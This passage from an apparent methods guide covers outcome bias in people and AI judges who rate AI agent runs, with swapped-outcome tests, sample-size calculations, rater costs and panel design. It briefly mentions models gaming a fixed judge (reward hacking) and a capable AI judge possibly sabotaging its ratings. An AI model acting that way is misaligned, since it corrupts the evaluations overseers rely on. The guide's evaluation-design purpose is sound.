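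Some people make a similar objection in forensic science, arguing that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who used a statistical model to show that when irrelevant context leads examiners to accept weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can increase markedly.

A rating pipeline can keep the lessons from an outcome by having raters lock the score before they learn the result and write their comments afterward. In the database example, a rater could comment that the agent should compare the disk's serial number with the new server's records before relying on a health check. That comment is more useful to a developer than a score of three.

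Comments that raters write after the reveal can still be biased, as the Rotterdam supervisors' comments probably were. Nobody should therefore turn them back into a score, and each recommendation should make sense without the result. For example, comparing serial numbers takes little effort and is sensible before any move, but replacing every disk that has a damaged sector is good advice only if it prevents enough failures to justify the cost.

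### When the rater already knows

Hiding the result is impossible if the rater used the system and saw what happened, or if everyone in the company has heard about the incident. The simplest solution is to find a rater from outside the company. If experts elsewhere would recognise the case, it may be possible to disguise it.

Gordon describes such a disguise in the training of Israeli intelligence officers, relying on accounts from colleagues who had served. Trainees read reports like those available before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, changed just enough to hide their origin, and estimate the likelihood of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict the war, although its lessons are widely taught. A company could similarly disguise a well-known failed run by changing the names, dates and table sizes.

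If every available rater knows the outcome, the next best option is to show them how uncertain it was when the agent acted. An expert who doesn't know the outcome can estimate the odds of failure for them. In the flood story, an expert's estimate of 5% almost eliminated the difference in perceived risk between the two endings. Still, more than half of the participants put the risk above 5%, so the rating form should display the estimate prominently.

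Showing raters what the decision maker paid attention to may also help. Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment in which people looked for a human figure in blurry photos and evaluators estimated how many had succeeded. Evaluators who had already seen the clear photos greatly overestimated this number. Showing them moving dots that marked where the first group had looked reduced the error. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a replay of what it had read before each step, though we found no test of this.

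The rater should then write down how the same steps could have led to the opposite result before scoring. The rating needs a label showing that the rater knew the outcome, so that nobody averages it with ratings from raters who didn't.

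## Testing a pool of raters for outcome bias

Ordinary ratings can't show whether a pool of raters has outcome bias, because failed runs usually contain worse work than successful ones. A swapped-outcome test solves this by giving different raters the same log with different endings. Van Sassen and colleagues tested supervisors this way, and their published figures make it possible to estimate how many raters such a test needs.

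### Writing the cases

The team should start with real trajectories that could plausibly have ended well or badly after the agent's last decision. In the database example, all three versions of the log are identical up to the switch. One ends with the shop running normally, another ends with the disk failure and the outage, and the third stops at the switch. An engineer who won't take the test should check that both endings are believable.

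The endings shouldn't contain information about the agent's work that is missing from the rest of the log. If only the bad ending includes the fact that the agent checked the wrong disk, the outcome gap no longer measures only bias. The Rotterdam study had this problem because its bad endings included the diagnosis that the trainee had overlooked. The team can avoid it by putting that kind of fact in all three versions, for instance by printing both disks' serial numbers next to the check. Even then, a failure may justify a small drop in the rating, such as the 0.23 points calculated earlier for a rater who had inspected every step.

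Some cases are too clear to show any bias, as the headache case may have been for the doctors tested by Plaum and colleagues. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, 46 parents rated other parents' decisions on a seven-point scale, with a good result, a bad result or no result given. They thought so poorly of a decision not to vaccinate a child that a bad result lowered its rating by only 0.11 points, compared with 1.39 points for a decision about a child's car sickness. A small pilot that leaves out the outcomes will identify cases with average ratings near the top or bottom of the scale, where an outcome has little room to change the rating.

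Keeping only the cases with the largest gaps would exaggerate the bias. In the pilot for the parents' study, the effect of the outcome ranged from *d* = 0.22 to *d* = 1.60 across 24 pairs, and the researchers used these effect sizes to choose the final tasks. Choosing cases this way is acceptable for comparing two pools on the same cases. To estimate the gap in everyday work, the team should draw cases at random from the trajectories that could have succeeded or failed.

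Raters who give every log the same score have no outcome gap, but their ratings don't distinguish good work from bad. The test therefore also needs pairs of logs that differ in the quality of the work. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted single faults into correct customer-service runs and compared how often AI judges flagged the faulty and original versions. One judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also flagged all 100 correct ones. A larger model with the same instructions flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones.

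The team could show human raters some copies of a log with the disk check removed. If this lowers the average rating by one point and a bad ending does the same, the raters are treating bad luck as seriously as a missing safety check.

### Assigning the versions

Each rater should see every case once, with equal numbers of good and bad results. With nine cases, three forms are enough:

| | Cases 1–3 | Cases 4–6 | Cases 7–9 |
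|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | Good result | Bad result | No result |
| Form B | Bad result | No result | Good result |
| Form C | No result | Good result | Bad result |

The team randomly assigns an equal number of raters to each form, so every case appears equally often with each ending. A case with unusually good work therefore can't create a gap between the endings in the pool's overall ratings. The team also shuffles the order of the cases for each rater.

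Raters who guess the purpose of the test may ignore outcomes while they take it and go back to using them afterwards. Showing a rater both versions of a case makes this more likely. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, point out that people tend to answer consistently when they notice that two questions match. Giving each rater good and bad endings on different cases makes the purpose less obvious. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, cite evidence that people may fail to identify the hypothesis even when they see both conditions.

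The test cases can go into the normal queue, as long as raters don't discuss them before everyone has finished. Van Sassen and colleagues ran their test during a training seminar and explained its purpose afterwards. Aiyer and colleagues excluded participants who guessed the hypothesis, but this had little effect on the results. A team should ask raters at the end what they thought the test was about, then calculate the gap with and without those who guessed it. It should also keep the test ratings out of the training data, since some of the endings are invented.

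AI judges are easier to test because a judge that keeps no memory between sessions can score all three versions of a case independently. One of Mohammadi's judges, run without random sampling, gave identical verdicts, confidence levels and reasons on all 151 pairs in which it received the same text twice. If such a judge gives a different score when only the ending changes, the ending caused the difference.

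### Calculating the gap

For each rater, the team subtracts the average score for cases with bad results from the average score for cases with good results. The mean of these differences is the pool's outcome gap. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of raters. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap.

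A rater's individual gap also depends on which cases they saw with a good ending. A rater whose three good endings happened to fall on the cases with the best work will appear biased. Subtracting each case's average rating across all raters before calculating the individual gaps removes most of this noise.

The versions without a result show whether good or bad results move the ratings more. In the parents' study, a good result raised the average rating by 0.76 points and a bad one lowered it by 0.85, but the balance varied by decision. For a decision about sports, the good result had about twice the effect of the bad one (1.59 against 0.76), while for car sickness the bad result had about three times the effect of the good one (1.39 against 0.44). If good results cause most of a pool's gap, the team should look for faults that raters have excused in successful runs, and if bad results do,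 it should look for sound work that they have marked down.

The interval accounts for chance differences between raters but not for the choice of cases. The gaps for the four decisions in the parents' study ranged from 0.50 to 2.35 points, so the result of a test with only a few cases could depend heavily on which cases it uses, however many raters take part.

### How many raters the test needs

The Rotterdam supervisors' gap was 1.01 points on a ten-point scale. Van Sassen and colleagues report a test statistic of *F*(1,61) = 40.92 for 62 supervisors. The square root of *F* is the gap divided by its standard error, which gives the spread of the individual gaps:

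standard error = 1.01 / √40.92 = 0.158

standard deviation = 0.158 × √62 = 1.24

The 95% interval for the supervisors' gap is therefore about 0.69 to 1.33 points.

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula is

raters = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.24 / 1.01)² ≈ 12,

and a correction for small samples raises the number to about 14.

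Showing that experts are less biased than generalists takes far more people than testing a single pool. If generalists have a gap of 1.01 and experts half that, the difference to detect is about 0.5 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of raters needed, and comparing two uncertain averages doubles that number. Each pool therefore needs about eight times as many people, or 97 after the correction, for a total of 194.

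These numbers assume that each rater sees three good and three bad endings. More cases would make the estimate of each rater's gap more precise, but they can't remove real differences between raters. The published figures don't separate those differences from noise in the estimates, so the next table assumes that noise accounts for half the variance in the supervisors' gaps, which fits the studies of individual differences described below.

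| Cases with an ending, per rater | Raters needed in each pool | Ratings needed in each pool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 | 582 |
| 12 | 73 | 876 |
| 24 | 61 | 1,464 |

Giving each rater more cases helps when experts are hard to find, but it requires more ratings in total. A team that can easily recruit more raters should instead give each one fewer cases, as long as the pool as a whole covers enough different cases. These figures all come from one group of Dutch doctors using a ten-point scale, so a team should recalculate them with the standard deviation from its own pilot.

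### Why small studies clear the experts

Suppose researchers test 14 generalists and 14 experts, and the true gap is one point for generalists and half a point for experts. The study has an 80% chance of finding a significant gap among the generalists but only about a 29% chance of finding one among the experts. In 57% of such studies, the generalists' gap would be significant and the experts' would not. The researchers might then wrongly report that experts aren't biased.

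A study can find a significant gap among generalists but not experts even when the experts are no less biased. If both pools have a true gap of 1.01, this would happen in about 16% of studies this size. Testing the difference between the pools directly, as in the earlier calculation from Weber and colleagues' figures, avoids mistaking this pattern for a benefit of expertise. But with 14 people in each pool, that test would detect a true halving of the bias only about 18% of the time.

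*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference. For example, a measured gap of 0.5 points among 14 experts isn't significant (*p* ≈ 0.16). The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2 points, so the experts might have no bias or as much bias as the Rotterdam supervisors.

### What a clean result requires

*Making 'null effects' informative* notes that no statistical procedure can confirm that a gap is exactly zero. A team can only show that the gap is too small to matter, and it has to decide beforehand how small that is. Studies of back pain, for example, set the threshold at 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better.

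For a rating pipeline, a team can calculate the limit from the earlier formula, in which the bias reverses any quality difference smaller than the outcome gap times the difference in success rates. If the team wants to preserve quality differences of 0.1 points between agents whose success rates differ by up to 25 percentage points, the outcome gap must stay below 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 points.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes using two one-sided tests. In this example, one tests whether the gap is below 0.4 and the other whether it is above −0.4. The lower limit is needed because raters who overcorrect for outcomes also distort training. The pool passes if both tests are significant at the 5% level, or equivalently, if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.4 and 0.4. If the outcome justifies a gap of 0.2 points, the limits should be −0.2 and 0.6 instead.

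With the Rotterdam standard deviation, an unbiased pool would need about 84 raters for an 80% chance of passing. A pool of 14 would almost never pass, because its 90% interval would be about 1.2 points wide and the permitted range is only 0.8. A small company with a few experts therefore can't certify them as unbiased with a six-case test. It can give them many more cases, or assume they are biased and hide the outcome from them.

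A very large pool can have a statistically significant gap and still pass. If the measured gap is 0.15 points and the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.25, the raters are biased, but too little to affect the rankings the team wants to protect.

### Whether individual scores are stable

A test that measures a pool's outcome bias well may still measure individual raters poorly. If noise accounts for half the variance in measured gaps on a six-case test, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.88 points. Even if 20 raters all had a true gap of 1, their measured gaps would typically range from about −0.6 to 2.6, so a manager who kept the lowest scorers and dismissed the highest would be choosing by chance.

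Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from repeatable differences between people. In Berthet (2021), *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, a test of outcome bias with 10 scenarios had a reliability of 0.57 among 157 students. A version with 24 scenarios reached 0.85 in a different group of 104 adults. Extrapolating these figures to six cases gives a reliability between about 0.44 and 0.59, which is the basis for assuming a reliability of 0.5.

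Other studies also suggest that susceptibility is fairly stable. Berthet and de Gardelle list reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.68 for tests with four pairs of cases, and 0.89 and 0.91 for tests with 16 scenarios. When people took the 16-scenario test twice, their scores correlated at 0.78. Berthet and de Gardelle caution that publication bias may have inflated the reliability estimates in their review.

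The 16-scenario test may also measure something besides outcome bias, because its good and bad results follow different decisions. The inventory's *outcome bias* page lists one item in which a man bets all his money at roulette and wins, and another in which a woman walks to an exam after her metro line breaks down and arrives too late. Someone who likes taking risks may rate the roulette bet highly whatever its result, and would get a high bias score every time.

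*Individual differences in cognitive biases* (Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov, 2015) is more convincing on this point. In the study, 243 undergraduates rated the same 10 decisions twice, a week apart, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. Reliability was 0.83, though people who remembered and repeated their first answers would also have looked consistently unbiased.

General tests of rationality are a poor substitute for a test of outcome bias. In Berthet's first experiment, outcome bias correlated at most 0.22 with any of seven other biases. Aczel and colleagues combined 13 bias tasks into a single score, and its reliability was only 0.37 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in another.

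Personality questionnaires don't help much either. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* tested four personal values and a liking for effortful thinking in 409 people, and found that only conformity predicted outcome bias. The version of the scenarios people read mattered far more, changing the gap by up to 2.4 points.

These studies tested students and members of the public, mostly on everyday decisions. The two studies of doctors described earlier had conflicting results on whether some doctors are consistently more biased than others. None of this research shows that a professional's outcome gap on one set of AI trajectories predicts their gap on another.

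A team can check this by retesting the same raters a few weeks later with new cases. Those with the smallest gaps will probably have larger ones the second time, because some of them were lucky the first time. If the pool's average gap is one point and a rater's measured gap is zero on six cases, that rater's true gap is probably about 0.5 but could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 1.7. With 24 cases, the best estimate falls to 0.2 and the range narrows to between −0.6 and 1.0.

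## Choosing raters and dividing the work among them

A rater can misjudge an AI agent's work because they don't understand it or because the result sways them. Expertise reduces misunderstanding, but results also sway doctors, auditors and coaches in their own fields. Whoever staffs a rating pipeline should therefore hire experts for their knowledge and use other measures to reduce outcome bias.

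### Why a larger panel doesn't remove outcome bias

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two problems differ. Several experts rate the same run, and the pipeline averages their scores. Knowing the result shifts every score by *b* points in the same direction. Apart from that, the scores scatter around the rating the work deserves with a standard deviation of *s*. For a panel of *n* experts, the expected squared distance between the average and the deserved rating is

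squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*.

If the outcome gap is one point, and success and failure contribute equally to it, *b* is 0.5. Let *s* be 1. A panel of three experts who know the result has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.33 = 0.58, and a panel of nine has 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36. Three experts who don't know the result have a squared error of 0.33, so hiding the result reduces error more than tripling the panel does. Matching those three would take twelve experts who know the result, and adding more could never bring the error below 0.25.

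### What raters cost in 2026

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI systems, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Typical pay is lower. Mercor, a platform that recruits experts for AI developers, claims an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). For AI training work of all kinds, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $50 in early December, and Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of about $31 early in the year.

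Pay rates also vary widely within each field. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised on 4 December 2026.

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

A high pay rate is weak evidence that a rater is good, because pay also depends on the platform. Some platforms pay less because they hire in other countries, but even for jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

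Generalists can cost much less than experts. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) paid online raters $15 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, 24 generalists cost as much as three software engineers at $120 an hour.

Suppose also that each rating takes an hour and that the generalists' scores scatter more widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The generalists also rate the work 0.6 points too high on average, because they don't know what the agent should have checked. Knowing that a run succeeded adds to this error, and knowing that it failed partly cancels it. If half the runs fail, the average squared error for generalists who know the result is 0.6² + 0.5² + 1.5²/*n*.

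| Panel | Knows the result | Squared error | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 engineers | Yes | 0.58 | $360 |
| 9 engineers | Yes | 0.36 | $1,080 |
| 3 engineers | No | 0.33 | $360 |
| 24 generalists | Yes | 0.70 | $360 |
| 24 generalists | No | 0.45 | $360 |

For the same money, generalists who don't know the result rate more accurately than engineers who do. Engineers are still worth their price when the result is hidden from them. No number of generalists could match three such engineers, because the generalists' lack of engineering knowledge alone adds 0.36 to the squared error.

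Generalists are better value when the work is easier to understand. At $360 per run, with the result hidden, their ratings are more accurate than the engineers' if ignorance shifts them by less than about 0.49 points. At $1,200 per run, the shift would have to be below 0.27 points, because hiring more generalists reduces the scatter but not this shift. A larger budget per run therefore favours experts, as long as they understand the work. If a more advanced agent led the engineers to misjudge its steps by 0.35 points, they would lose their advantage at $360, even if the generalists did no worse.

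### What to look for besides credentials

Recruiters mostly screen for knowledge of the field. According to Fortune, an AI system interviews applicants to Mercor about their area of expertise, and staff then review the interview. Such an interview probably reveals little about how fairly someone evaluates other people's decisions.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding procedure at Forum AI, which builds automated evaluation systems from expert judgment. Forum AI requires knowledge of the field but does not consider it sufficient. It prefers people whose conclusions other professionals regularly challenge, such as analysts and investigators. Every candidate works through ambiguous cases and cases with known scores, and Forum AI judges how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is.

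The Rotterdam supervisors gave sensible reasons for scores that depended on how the patient fared, so a biased rater could do very well in an exercise that judges candidates by their reasoning. An employer can correct for this by turning the exercise into a swapped-outcome test, with about 24 cases per candidate if the results will be used to rank individuals.

Practice at the exact task may make raters more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited online raters without regard to their fact-checking ability and had them check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice. By then a single rater was more accurate than a majority vote had been in the first round (80.6%). Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters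 dropping out. The experiment also didn't test whether knowing an outcome would bias the raters' judgments.

An applicant may also have a record of feedback comparing their earlier ratings with a trusted standard. Few applicants will have one, but an employer can create it during training. New raters could score 50 runs that a panel of experts has already rated without knowing whether they succeeded, and see the panel's score after each one. Raters would then learn whether they keep scoring failed runs lower than the panel does.

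If the pipeline can hide the result from raters, a small outcome gap matters little, and the employer should choose raters for their knowledge and practice. A small gap matters most for incident reviews, where everyone knows what went wrong.

### How many experts should rate each run

Posner, Caplan and Cheney showed in 1991 that the severity of an injury changes reviewers' verdicts. They later measured how often experts disagree. In *Variation in expert opinion in medical malpractice review* (1996), 30 anesthesiologists reviewed 103 malpractice claims, and their agreement on whether the care had been appropriate had a kappa of only 0.37. At that kappa, if reviewers approve of the care in half of all claims, two reviewers would disagree on almost a third of them.

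A panel averages out this kind of disagreement. In the illustration, going from one expert to three who don't know the result lowers the squared error from 1.00 to 0.33. Adding six more lowers it only to 0.11 and costs another $720 per run.

The benefit is probably smaller, because raters make some of the same mistakes. In the first round of fact-checking by Jain and colleagues, each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average. If the raters had erred independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time instead of 80.6%, so many raters evidently made mistakes on the same sentences. A shared mistake has the same effect as *b* in the formula, and adding people with the same training won't remove it. A panel for the database agent might therefore include a storage engineer and someone who runs online shops.

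A team can reasonably start with three experts who score each run separately. If their scores differ by more than two points, the team can add two more experts. Forum AI also takes deep disagreements to a larger group and settles them by majority vote if necessary. The team should keep the individual scores as well as the average, because knowing the outcome can change the rating a lot when the scores are widely spread.

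### Dividing the work

Having three experts rate every step of every run is expensive, and much of the work doesn't require them. The next table shows a possible way to divide the work for 1,000 runs, using the same hourly rates and, again, invented hours.

| Job | Who does it | Knows the result | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | Experts | No | 50 | $6,000 |
| Rate the process in 150 difficult runs | Three experts per run | No | 450 | $54,000 |
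| Rate the process in the other 850 | Three generalists per run | No | 2,550 | $38,250 |
| Rate 50 of those 850 again, chosen at random | Three experts per run | No | 150 | $18,000 |
| Check all 1,000 results | Generalists or AI judges | Yes | 250 | $3,750 |
| Reconcile process and result in 100 runs | A separate expert | Yes | 50 | $6,000 |

The total is $126,000, compared with $360,000 for having three experts rate every run. Someone has to pick the difficult runs without knowing how they ended. Good candidates are runs where the agent deleted data, the task spans several fields or the generalists' scores are far apart.

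The random sample catches faults that the generalists all miss and so don't disagree about. If one in ten of the easier runs has such a fault, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one. If only one in fifty does, the chance falls to 64%, so a team that worries about rare but serious faults needs a larger sample.

Only the reconciler sees both the process rating and the result. The reconciler looks for facts about the process that the raters missed. If they missed nothing, the process rating stays as it is and the result goes into a separate column. If they missed something, such as the wrongly checked disk in the database example, the reconciler points it out to the engineers and asks for a new rating, without mentioning the outage.

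Forum AI already separates the people who write the criteria from most of those who apply them. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed senior practitioners about AI-written answers to news questions and turned the interviews into written standards. Two experts who had not helped write the standards then labelled answers independently. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.83 for the type of source cited, 0.72 for whether the answer was neutral, and 0.65 for the direction of any political lean, which was just below the team's minimum of 0.67.

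These figures are much better than the 0.37 for malpractice claims, but telling a newspaper from a scholarly journal is easier than judging a doctor's care. The experiment also had no group of experts working without the standards, so it can't show how much the standards helped.

Goldfarb and colleagues then tuned an AI judge to reproduce the experts' labels. Its agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for two AI agents that had to write their own criteria. This comparison favours the tuned judge, because the other two never saw an expert's label and had only one chance to revise their work. But it does show that a capable model didn't guess what these experts meant by a bad source.

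### Making a few expert ratings go further

Expert ratings can also guide the people who do most of the rating. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start with a small set of expert-labelled comparisons. They train a reward model (which learns to predict preferences) on a non-expert's labels, then estimate how much each label improves or worsens the model's predictions of the expert's choices. The labels that worsen those predictions most show where the non-expert's judgment differs from the expert's.

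In a simulation, the expert labelled 432 pairs of answers and the non-expert 8,218. The non-expert gave the wrong weight to qualities such as correctness and length. Using the method to correct those weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%, and about 50 expert labels were enough to guide the correction. In a test on real data, human checkers found that 47 of 100 labels the method had flagged as harmful were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels.

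The simulated non-expert had the wrong priorities but scored each quality exactly as the expert did, so we can't tell from the 15.8% whether the method helps raters who fail to notice a missing safety check. The method might work better against outcome bias, where the rater sees the same steps as the expert but gives the ending too much weight, though nobody has tried this yet. The expert would have to label the small set without knowing the results, or the method would pass the expert's own outcome bias on to the other raters.

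Another option is to train an AI judge on a few expert ratings and use it to rate the rest. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used such a judge to train models on tasks without a checkable answer. A model that trains against a fixed judge eventually learns to get higher scores without doing better work, so they kept collecting new expert feedback and updating the judge. This matched the performance of training on expert scores alone, with a third as many expert ratings for short stories and a tenth as many for research plans. Judges that learned only from scores were much easier to exploit than judges that also learned from the expert's written reasoning, so it helps to have experts explain their ratings.

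The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger AI model, and human experts may be less consistent. The method would also carry any outcome bias in the expert's ratings into the judge's score for every run.

Reconciling many ratings also requires knowing how each rater tends to err. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings from people and AI judges with a statistical model that estimates both the quality of the answers and each rater's habits. One habit of AI judges is favouring whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge prefers answer A by odds of 9 to 1 when A comes first, but has no preference when B comes first. If coming first multiplies either answer's odds by the same factor, that factor is 3, and the judge's preference for A without the effect of order is 3 to 1.

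A judge that sees only one order doesn't provide enough information for this calculation. Likewise, if every rater knew that a run failed, no statistical model can separate how much of the low score is due to knowing about the failure and how much is due to the work. Reconciling the ratings always requires some from people who didn't know the outcome.

### Combining human raters with AI judges

People and AI judges make different mistakes, which is the reason to use both. Jain and colleagues had an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters could see the sources the AI had found but not its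 verdict. These gains may be slightly overstated because the team chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on a much wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents, and found it harder to make work. Committees of three generalists were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. Choosing the correct source whenever either was right would have given 78.0%, but none of the tested methods for choosing between them came close. Across 260 combinations of data, raters and confidence measures, even the best method in each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better of the two sources alone.

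If people review only the cases where an AI judge has low confidence, they never see its confident mistakes. The random sample in the division of labor above protects against this.

Help from an AI system can also make people repeat its mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI system. In Shi and colleagues' data, unassisted committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while committees given a list of Sonnet's candidate answers and reasons were right on only 20.6%. The raters and conditions weren't fully matched, so the help may not explain the whole drop. Once the fact-checkers had more practice, the sources no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

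Jain and colleagues argue that human raters will still have something to add once AI judges are better at everything, because people remain the authority on what people value and a capable AI judge might sabotage its ratings. Even if a good enough model could predict what a human committee would decide, developers would still need real committees to check the predictions.

For now, adding a person to an AI judge also helps more than adding a second AI judge. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, but only 0.41 between those of people and a model. That advantage could shrink if the person and the AI judge both know the outcome, since both may then mark down the same sound steps. At least one of them should rate the process without knowing the result, and the AI judge should give the person evidence from the log instead of its verdict.

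### Which raters suit which task

| Task | Who rates the process | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Code or mathematics with reliable tests | AI judges with expert-written criteria, plus experts on a random sample | A program |
| Routine agent work with a complete log | Generalists without the result, plus experts on irreversible steps | Generalists or AI judges |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Three experts who practise the exact task, without the result | A different expert |
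| Work with a log that may be incomplete or false | Experts, who score it before and after seeing the result | The reconciler, who asks what new fact justifies any change |
| An incident that everyone knows about | Outside experts, or insiders with a small outcome gap on a long test | Nobody, since the result is known |
| Work that experts can no longer judge | Nobody can do so reliably | Programs, over many runs |
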